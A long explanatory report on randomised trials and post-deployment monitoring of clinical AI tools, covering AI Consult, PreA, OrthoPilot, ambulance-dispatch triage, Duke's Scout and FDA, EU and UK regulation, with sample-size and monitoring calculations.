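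Six patients died and 27 were admitted to hospital during the trial. Independent reviewers did not link any of these events to AI Consult. An unplanned exploratory analysis of deaths and hospital admissions included 14 patients with either event in the AI group and 17 in the comparison group. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.30 to 1.94. The trial therefore can't rule out nearly double the odds of death or admission, although the abstract describes the tool as safe. Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge that the trial was too small to detect rare harms.

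### Safe advice that clinicians seldom followed in full

The physicians reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts. They rated 494 as definitely safe and appropriate and 424 as mostly so, a total of about 92%. They considered 42 (4.2%) at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate.

Clinical officers followed the advice fully in 195 of the 1,000 cases (19.5%), partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The physicians considered 716 of the officers' decisions about following the advice (71.6%) unjustified. If they approved all 195 cases of full adherence, they approved only 89 of the other 805 decisions.

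These figures probably overstate how often clinicians ignored good advice. A red alert can contain several suggestions, and a clinician who follows the most important one may skip a request for more history. Clinicians also know things that aren't in the record, such as whether a patient can afford a test. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer quoted in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), finds the advice helpful about half the time, and less helpful but seldom wrong the rest of the time.

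The review covered only red alerts, so it can't show how often AI Consult gave a green tick to a visit with a serious mistake. Such misses would also matter for safety, since a green tick may reassure a clinician who would otherwise have checked again.

### How many patients a trial needs

The number of patients needed in each group of an ordinary randomised trial is roughly:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

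Here p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates without and with the tool. The constant 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A trial needs about 10,800 patients per group to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2.0% to 1.5%.

A cluster-randomised trial needs more, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. The design effect is the factor by which the sample has to grow:

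Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

The number of patients per cluster is m. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of variation in the outcome that comes from differences between clusters. Clustering makes no difference if ρ is 0, but if ρ is 1, all of a clinician's patients have the same result, so 90 of them provide no more information than one.

If ρ is 0.01 and each clinician sees 90 patients, about the average in the AI Consult trial, the design effect is 1 + 89 × 0.01 = 1.89. The required sample is then about 20,400 patients per group, or 40,800 in total, with about 450 clinicians. Uneven numbers of patients per clinician would raise these figures.

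Agweyu and colleagues planned for about 9,000 patients because they hoped to detect a much larger effect, a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. They assumed a design effect of 1.5, which implies a ρ of about 0.006. Halving treatment failure would be remarkable for software that only gives advice, especially in clinics that already audit their care. The trial was therefore likely to be inconclusive if the benefit was modest.

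Running the trial for longer at Penda would not have solved this. However many patients a clinician sees, they provide no more information than 1/ρ independent patients would. If ρ is 0.01, the limit is 100 patients per clinician, or 10,300 for all 103 clinicians. If ρ is 0.006, the limit for all 103 is about 17,000. Both totals are below the 21,600 independent patients needed to detect a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%, so researchers would have to recruit clinicians from elsewhere.

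Agweyu and colleagues report that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in hospital admissions and deaths, and they decided not to extend their own trial. These events are much rarer than treatment failure, and even without clustering, a trial would need roughly 125,000 patients to detect a fall in their rate from 0.37% to 0.28%.

Bilal Mateen, the senior researcher on the trial, gave a figure of about 139,000 patients in the Michigan Public article, which links it to treatment failure. Under the assumptions above, a trial of that size could detect a fall in treatment failure from 2.0% to about 1.7%, while 40,800 patients should be enough to detect a fall to 1.5%. Mateen may have had the smaller effect in mind, or the figure may refer to the rarer events.

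### PreA, a chatbot before the specialist visit

At many Chinese hospitals, patients go directly to a specialist without seeing a primary care doctor first. PreA is an LLM chatbot that interviews these patients on their phones and writes a report for the specialist with their history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of PreA with 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. The analysis included 2,069 patients, who were randomly assigned to use PreA alone, use it with help from staff, or go straight to the consultation.

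Consultations lasted an average of 3.14 minutes for patients who had used PreA by themselves, 3.17 minutes for those who had used it with help from staff, and 4.41 minutes for those who had not used it. Patients therefore seem to have managed well without help. Doctors spent about 11 seconds longer reading the PreA report than the control report, so the net saving was just over a minute per patient, which would add up to about half an hour for a doctor who sees 28 patients in a shift.

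Patients did not save time. They spent 3.5 minutes with the chatbot first, so the chat and consultation together took about 6.7 minutes. In *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Basu (2026) points out that PreA moved some of the work from doctors to patients. Basu also questions whether a shorter consultation is an improvement when the usual one lasts only four minutes. It could be if the doctor uses the saved minute for someone who needs it more, but the trial did not measure whether this happened.

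Doctors rated the PreA reports much more useful for coordinating care than the control reports (3.69 out of 5, compared with 1.73). But the control reports contained only the patient's age and sex, so almost any summary would have scored better. Patients who used PreA found communication with the doctor easier (3.99, compared with 3.44). They knew they had used a new tool, which may have affected their answers.

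Tao and colleagues also report that participating doctors saw 28.5 patients per shift, compared with 24.8 for similar doctors who did not take part. This comparison was not randomised, and doctors who agree to test a time-saving tool may already work faster than their colleagues.

The researchers found no detectable difference between doctors' notes with and without PreA. They take this as evidence that doctors did not simply copy the chatbot's suggestions. If so, it also suggests that PreA shortened consultations without changing doctors' decisions. The researchers did not check the diagnoses against a reference standard or follow patients for repeat visits or harm, so the trial can't show whether anything went wrong in the shorter consultations.

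### OrthoPilot at one hospital

In *Evidence-Grounded AI for Musculoskeletal Care*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested OrthoPilot, an LLM system for patients with bone, joint and muscle problems. It searches the hospital's records and medical literature, then suggests diagnoses, surgical plans, orders, discharge summaries and rehabilitation plans for doctors to review. From September 2025 to April 2026, they randomly assigned 8,240 inpatients at Ruijin Hospital in Shanghai to care with or without OrthoPilot.

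Patients in the OrthoPilot group had shorter stays, and 13.06 patients were treated per bed over the eight months, compared with 11.90. Doctors were less likely to spend more than nine minutes on a discharge summary. Their ratings of mental demand fell from 65 to 49 out of 100, and their ratings of frustration fell from 53 to 39. The share of patients who were positive about their rehabilitation advice at discharge rose from 52% to 61%.

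The length-of-stay and workload results are promising, but doctors knew when they had the tool and also decided when patients could leave. A doctor who is enthusiastic about OrthoPilot might discharge patients in the OrthoPilot group a little earlier. The bed turnover figure should be read with particular caution because the trial allocated patients rather than wards. Two groups of equal size can differ in patients per bed only if each group has its own beds or the researchers calculate the figure from length of stay.

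A shorter stay is good for patients only if they don't come back with complications. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established a lasting benefit after discharge. To do so, they would need to compare readmissions, complications and mobility some months later.

It is also unclear how well OrthoPilot would work at other hospitals. The researchers built it on Ruijin's own records, and its diagnostic accuracy averaged 82% on past cases from that hospital. At 60 other hospitals it averaged 73%, ranging from 46% to 94%. Single-site trials like this one are common. Basu cites a review in which 63% of randomised trials of clinical AI took place at one site.

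### Randomised evidence on triage

The soundest randomised evidence on triage comes from ambulance dispatch, before patients reach the hospital. In *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026) studied situations at two Swedish dispatch centres in which at least two low-priority patients were waiting for the same ambulance. A model estimated each patient's risk from the notes and answers recorded during the emergency call. In a randomly chosen half of the situations, the dispatcher saw which patient the model rated at highest risk. The dispatcher then discussed the choice with the nurses and sent the ambulance.

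The researchers counted a choice as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient whose vital signs were worst when the crew measured them. Dispatchers chose correctly in 68.3% of situations with the model and 62.5% without it, or about one more correct choice in every 17 situations. The ambulance crews did not know which dispatchers had seen the model's output, so they had no reason to favour one group in their measurements.

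The result is only just statistically significant (p = 0.047). The researchers stopped after 1,245 situations instead of the planned 1,500 because they needed the results for a doctoral thesis. This is less worrying than stopping because the results look good, and they had written the analysis code before extracting the outcome data. The trial shows that the sicker patient more often got the first ambulance, but it does not show that patients recovered better as a result.

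One emergency department study reports far larger benefits, but its evidence is weak. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026) compared Infermedica, a commercial AI tool, with the ESI and the Manchester Triage System, another five-level scale. The study covered 18,000 patients at one Istanbul hospital over 23 days. Average waits were 15 minutes with the AI tool, 25 with the ESI and 35 with the Manchester system. The odds of death in the department were 61% lower with the AI tool than with the Manchester system.

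The paper describes the patients as randomised but also calls the study observational. The ethics committee approved the study in June 2025, seven months after data collection had ended, and waived consent on the grounds that there was no intervention beyond standard care. The study excluded patients who needed immediate lifesaving treatment, yet it puts 10% to 20% of each group in a category that includes such patients. The reviewers checked 300 cases per group for errors, but the table gives error counts out of 6,000. The satisfaction scores are also hard to believe, since among thousands of patients, every score was from 8 to 10 in the AI group and from 6 to 8 in the Manchester group. Hospitals should not rely on the results until someone explains these problems.

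Reviews disagree about whether other randomised trials exist. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence–Based Nursing Interventions for Chronic Illness Care* reports that a 2025 Korean review of emergency triage included five randomised trials. *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments* covers six studies from many of the same countries and describes them as observational studies, cross-sectional evaluations and system development trials. Both list 146 patients for their smallest study, so they probably overlap. The Korean review also used a checklist meant for observational studies, so "randomised" may be a labelling mistake.

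In a larger review from October 2026, *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, Ashour, Sami and colleagues pooled four studies of adult emergency patients and found an AUC of 0.87 for predicting critical illness or deterioration. They caution that this result does not establish better patient outcomes, and they call for prospective studies at several sites.

### What CONSORT-AI adds to trial reports

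CONSORT is the standard checklist for reporting randomised trials. CONSORT-AI, an extension from 2020, adds 14 items because the same AI tool can behave differently with another software version, other input data or less experienced users. Among other things, researchers should report:

- who should use the tool and at what point in the patient's care;
- which version of the algorithm they tested;
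- how they obtained the input data and handled poor or missing data;
- what the output was and how it contributed to decisions;
- what errors the tool made and how they looked for them;
- whether and how other people can get access to the tool or its code.

The AI Consult trial followed CONSORT-AI, but its report leaves the model version unclear. Agweyu and colleagues published the full prompt and named the model as the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, but the trial began in April 2025. Either the date is wrong or the model changed after the first patients had enrolled, in which case the results combine two versions of the tool. Spangler and colleagues were clearer, giving the dates of both occasions when they retrained their model during their trial.

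The item on errors is also useful, though researchers can satisfy it with a partial analysis, such as a review of red alerts alone. Like DECIDE-AI, the guideline covers reporting, not the quality of the design.

### Better process without better outcomes

AI Consult improved what clinicians wrote, but the trial did not show that it reduced treatment failures. Several explanations are possible, and more than one may be true.

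The trial team's main explanation is that bad outcomes are rare. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, notes in the University of Birmingham's announcement that many primary care patients have illnesses that get better without much treatment. Even a real improvement in clinicians' reasoning may therefore change few outcomes. The adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 is consistent with this explanation, but also with chance.

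Clinicians may also have followed too little of the advice. Suppose that full adherence halves the risk of treatment failure, but clinicians follow the advice fully for only a fifth of patients and the others gain nothing. The failure rate would fall from 2.0% to 1.8%, and detecting this would take well over 100,000 patients per group. The trial introduced no new incentives to use the advice, whereas managers and colleagues coached clinicians in the earlier Penda study. The trial's result is therefore a fair estimate of what happens when a clinic switches the tool on and leaves staff to decide how to use it.

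The comparison group may also have benefited from the tool. Many of its clinicians had probably used AI Consult before the trial, and some may have kept the habits they learned. Agweyu and colleagues discuss clinicians sharing ideas with each other, but not this earlier experience. Both would make the tool look less effective than it is.

Follow-up of 14 days would miss some important benefits. Njeri describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She would have diagnosed a cold and sent him home, but AI Consult prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect. Without the alert, the boy might have recovered from the cold within two weeks and counted as a treatment success, with the defect still undiagnosed.

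Short follow-up is a weaker explanation for the lack of measured benefit in common long-term conditions. Treating high blood pressure prevents strokes over many years, but clinicians with AI Consult did not diagnose or treat it more often, so longer follow-up could not reveal a benefit from additional treatment.

The remaining possibility is that the tool improved the notes much more than the care. Fuller notes may have raised the physicians' ratings, as they may have in the earlier Penda study. The results for antibiotics, malaria and blood pressure depend less on how much a clinician writes, and none of them improved. This is the strongest evidence against a large benefit, although some of these comparisons were too small to rule out a moderate one.

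A larger trial could address the problem of rare outcomes, but it would not show whether advice fails because clinicians ignore it or because following it makes little difference. Researchers could separate these explanations by randomising clinicians to usual care, coaching alone, the tool alone, or the tool with coaching. They could also focus on patients more likely to be harmed by a mistake, such as young infants with a fever. Treatment fails more often in these groups, so a trial could detect the same relative benefit with fewer patients.

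## Monitoring after the pilot, when models and hospitals change

A pilot or trial tests one version of a tool with particular patients and staff, usually for a few weeks or months. A hospital may then use the tool for years, while its patients, its ways of working and the software itself all change. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of change in the data:

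- Covariate shift: the inputs change. A nearby children's hospital closes, for example, and an emergency department starts to see more infants.
- Label shift: the condition becomes more or less common, as flu does in winter.
- Concept drift: the same inputs come to mean something different, as a lactate order would if doctors started to test everyone with a fever.

Record-keeping changes too. If a hospital adopts a broader definition of sepsis, its recorded sepsis rate will rise even though its patients are no sicker.

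With LLM tools, the supplier may also update or replace the underlying model, which can change the advice while the screen looks the same to clinicians. The AI Consult trial may have included two versions of GPT-4o for this reason.

### When a successful warning looks like a false alarm

A tool that works changes the outcomes researchers use to judge it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients will deteriorate unless someone treats them early. A tool flags 80 of those 100 and 90 of the other patients. In a silent trial, nobody acts on the flags. Once the tool is live, staff treat the flagged patients early and prevent 50 of the 80 from deteriorating.

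| | Silent trial | Live use |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and deteriorated | 80 | 30 |
| Flagged but did not deteriorate | 90 | 140 |
| Not flagged but deteriorated | 20 | 20 |
| Not flagged and did not deteriorate | 810 | 810 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 80% | 60% |
| Share of flags that look correct | 47% | 18% |

The model is as good as before, but its 50 successes now count as false alarms. A hospital that looked only at these figures might switch off a tool that was preventing harm. Retraining the model on the live records could be worse, because it would learn that 50 patients with dangerous signs were safe and might then give no warning for similar patients.

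Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, call the treatments that cause this problem "confounding medical interventions". Excluding treated patients doesn't solve it, since staff tend to treat the sickest patients. Ansari and colleagues use causal inference, methods for estimating what would have happened without the treatment. These estimates depend on the quality of the records of why staff treated some patients and not others. Hiding the alert for a small random share of patients would give a clearer answer, but this is hard to justify once there is good evidence that the alert helps.

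### Ways to monitor a tool

Input checks give the earliest warning because they don't require knowing what happened to the patient. Software can count missing values, look for impossible ones and compare this month's patients with those in the validation study. A sudden rise in missing blood pressures may simply mean a data connection has broken. But a change in the inputs doesn't show whether accuracy has changed, and checking each input separately can miss a change in how they combine. For example, average age and average blood pressure could both stay the same while more of the older patients arrive with low blood pressure.

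A calibration chart compares predictions with outcomes over time. One simple version divides the number of events each week by the number the model predicted, and then smooths the result:

z_t = λ × x_t + (1 − λ) × z_(t−1)

Here x_t is this week's ratio of observed to expected events, z_t is the smoothed ratio, and λ sets how much weight the latest week gets. Suppose the model predicts 50 admissions a week and the true ratio rises from 1.0 to 1.3. With λ at 0.2, the smoothed ratio would be about 1.06 after one week, 1.11 after two and 1.15 after three. The usual alarm limit would be 1.14, so the chart would typically give a warning in the third week. Without smoothing, the limit would have to be about 1.42 to avoid frequent false alarms, and the weekly ratio would exceed it in only about one week in five.

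Sensitivity takes much longer to check if the condition is rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 70%, a hospital needs about 137 patients with the condition. A hospital with 10 such patients a month would need more than a year to see that many. By then, a model whose sensitivity had fallen to 70% would have missed about 41 of the 137, 14 more than at 80%.

Expert review of a random sample can reveal mistakes that nobody noticed at the time. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays that software has reported as normal. Without this check, doctors might discover a missed tumour only when the patient returned with symptoms. The same paper warns against relying on incident reports, because staff report few of the problems they have with medical devices.

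Override rates, the share of recommendations that clinicians reject, are easy to collect but hard to interpret. A rate could rise because the advice has become worse or because staff are tired of alerts, and it could fall because the advice has improved or because clinicians have stopped checking it. Reviewing a few overridden and a few accepted recommendations each month would help to distinguish these explanations.

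### Few monitoring methods have been through clinical use

Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, reviewed 39 sources that described specific monitoring methods. Only 9 reported that anyone had tested or used the methods in clinical practice. A third of the sources were opinion papers or narrative reviews, and another third were simulations.

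| What the method tracks | Sources that describe it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy, such as sensitivity or the share of correct flags | 27 |
| AUC and similar measures | 11 |
| Calibration | 6 |
| Distribution of the model's outputs | 6 |
| Later outcomes or substitutes for them | 4 |
| Influence of each input on the output | 4 |
| How common the predicted condition is | 4 |
| Differences between patient groups | 3 |

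Input checks were the most common way to look for a risk of declining performance, but the review gives no total for them. Only one source reported monitoring differences between patient groups in practice. This is a serious gap, because accuracy can fall sharply for a small group without much effect on the overall figure.

The most popular measures also require the correct answer for each patient, which hospitals often lack or learn only months later. Andersen and colleagues found few arguments for choosing these measures and suspect that tradition played a part. Their search ended in November 2023, so it missed most work on LLMs. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* also mentions only a few recent reports from working systems.

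### The Scout trial at Duke

Duke University Health System has published one of the more complete accounts of moving an LLM tool from a trial into routine use. Its tool, Scout, searches and summarises one patient's record at a time and links each claim to its source. It doesn't diagnose or recommend treatment, though staff have used it to draft parts of discharge summaries.

In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues tested Scout with 20 clinicians and other staff from seven specialties. A senior physician in each specialty designed a realistic task and chose ten patients' records for it. Each participant completed five cases with Scout and five with the ordinary record system, starting with one or the other at random. This crossover design compares each person's work with the tool to their own work without it.

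The average time per case, including the wait for Scout's answers, fell from 9.7 minutes to 6.0, a reduction of 37.6% (95% confidence interval 31.1% to 43.5%). Participants' ratings of their workload fell from 33 to 24 out of 100. The senior physicians then scored the finished work from 0 to 10 without knowing whether participants had used Scout. Work done with Scout scored 0.84 points higher for completeness and at most slightly lower for accuracy and relevance.

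This is good evidence that Scout speeds up work on unfamiliar records. But the participants did not know the patients, so a doctor who has looked after someone all week may save less time. Only one physician scored each specialty's work, and the team that built Scout also ran the trial.

Gao and colleagues also tried using another LLM, GPT-4.1, to check Scout's answers against the records. They manually reviewed 187 claims from five patients' outputs. GPT-4.1 had flagged 17 of these as unsupported, but 11 of those were supported. It caught all six claims that lacked support, including two that were true but poorly cited. Six is too few to show that it rarely misses errors, because a checker that missed 39% of them would still have a 5% chance of catching all six.

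### From 213 users to a whole health system

Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, followed Scout from September 2025 to August 2026. During these 11 months, 2,635 people used it for 80,465 tasks. Duke first gave access to 213 experienced collaborators alongside the trial, and then to groups such as psychiatry and cardiology. From January to April 2026, Duke's security staff tested whether Scout could leak data between patients and could not make it do so. They found other weaknesses, including audit logs that nobody could independently verify, and the developers fixed them.

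On 9 July 2026 Duke opened Scout to 8,306 accounts, but users first had to complete a course of about 11 minutes. Another 1,768 people started using it within 29 days. Of the earlier users the researchers could follow for long enough, 60% used it in the month after their first and 46% in the sixth month.

Users can save a prompt as a "SmartTask" and share it. The more people who will use a SmartTask, the more evidence Duke requires:

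| Number of users | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | The user checks every output |
| About 1 to 5 | More than 85% success for accuracy, completeness and relevance on at least 5 patients |
| About 6 to 20 | Evaluation of at least 30 runs, including safety, with central review and teaching material |
| All eligible staff | Formal approval, then continuing automated checks, with major findings reported to the oversight group |

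Matching the evidence to the number of users is sensible, but the second step is weak. With five patients, a SmartTask must succeed on all five to exceed 85%, and one that works only 70% of the time has about a 17% chance of passing. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has independently validated the thresholds. SmartTasks accounted for only 19% of use, so the main safeguard for most uses was a clinician checking the answer.

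Duke found a fault that shows why monitoring has to continue after a trial. In April 2026, clinicians testing a discharge summary task noticed that Scout sometimes misread descriptions of doses and added them up incorrectly. The results looked plausible, and only people who knew how doctors write such notes could spot the mistake. Duke instructed Scout to copy medication details word for word and never calculate doses, first in that task and later for all users. No incorrect output from the task had reached a patient's record.

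In May, the developers found that part of the search could fail after Scout had checked for evidence, so Scout could, in principle, give an answer with nothing to support it. The developers moved the check to just before the final answer and added two automatic tests that run before every new release. By then the trial had been over for months and Scout had passed its security review.

Updates to an LLM tool can also change more than the model. Between May and July, Duke phased out the option to search a patient's entire history and replaced it with a two-year window, partly to cut costs. Users can still enter earlier dates, but if they forget, a summary could omit an operation from three years ago. The study did not re-test accuracy after this change. Yeh and colleagues also lacked a complete record of incidents, so they could not establish whether Scout was safe for patients.

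### What regulators require

In the United States, makers of medical devices must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and must re-test a device when they change its design. Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that an AI tool's performance can drift even when its design stays the same. FDA draft guidance, quoted in HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*, advises manufacturers to have a plan for monitoring performance after launch, but the draft is not binding.

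Manufacturers can agree some changes with the FDA in advance through a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes and how the manufacturer will test them. For example, a plan might allow a manufacturer to retrain a sepsis model every year if sensitivity stays above 80% on new patients. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer doesn't need a new submission for each change it covers.

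These duties apply only to software that counts as a medical device. In its January 2026 guidance on decision support, the FDA considers whether the software supports or replaces a clinician's judgement, and whether the clinician can independently review the basis for its advice (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). Software that analyses medical images remains a device. Monitoring of tools that are not devices depends largely on hospitals and vendors.

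In a discussion paper on generative AI published in August 2026, the FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a product's launch in return for closer monitoring afterwards. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* page states that the paper is not draft guidance and changes no policy. The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that formal policy may be months or years away. Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, reports that the agency has commissioned a system for tracking AI devices in use, which now number more than 1,600.

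In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to monitor their products after launch and report serious incidents. The AI Act will add duties for AI in many medical devices. Hospitals will have to monitor these tools, keep their logs and tell the manufacturer about risks. Changes that the manufacturer planned and an outside body assessed in advance won't need a new assessment. The Act originally set August 2027 as the start date for these duties, but in late 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay. As of December 2026, device law therefore still sets the main duties after launch.

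Great Britain has had stricter monitoring rules since June 2025. Manufacturers must have a surveillance plan and report serious incidents to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). The rules cover software that counts as a medical device but were not written specifically for LLMs. In October 2026, American and British officials were still discussing frameworks better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

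### Does a new version need a new trial?

The cheapest way to check an update is a regression test, which runs the new version on stored cases with known answers. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) argues for relying heavily on repeated regression tests. In 2024, the firm's consultant proposed running them nightly to catch a supplier changing its model without notice. Innolitics sells regulatory services to AI companies, so it has an interest in lighter requirements before launch. But its argument has force, because a trial of an old version provides little evidence about a new one that behaves differently.

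Stored cases are a poor test for new kinds of mistake. If a new version makes a serious error in 1% of cases, a test on 200 cases has about a 13% chance of finding none. The cases may also have entered the new model's training data, which would inflate its score. Stored cases also can't reveal a change in the live data, such as the new image format that made the Toronto model fail.

A silent re-test would catch many such problems. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) asks the FDA for examples of when silent testing provides enough evidence. A hospital can re-test efficiently by running both versions on the same live patients, showing staff only the old version's output and reviewing the cases where the two differ. If the versions differ for 4% of 2,000 patients, reviewers have 80 cases to read instead of 2,000. Reviewers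 should also read some cases where the versions agree, since both may be wrong.

The argument for a new trial is that neither test shows how clinicians will respond. A new model might write more persuasive explanations, so that doctors accept its mistakes more often, or raise so many alerts that doctors ignore them. But a trial for every update is unrealistic, because the supplier might withdraw the tested version before a large enough trial ended.

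The FDA is considering a range of requirements for changes to a tool, from internal documentation to authorisation before release. The most reasonable requirement depends on what has changed. A regression test is probably enough for a small correction that leaves the tool's advice almost unchanged. A new underlying model or source of data calls for a silent re-test as well, followed by a few weeks of close monitoring. A new trial makes sense when the tool takes on a different role, such as when software that used to draft discharge summaries starts to recommend which patients can go home.

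Hospitals can test a new version of a model before using it only if they know the change is coming. They should ask vendors for advance notice and for the right to keep the old version until testing is complete. If a vendor can replace the model overnight, the hospital needs automatic daily tests and a way to switch the tool off.
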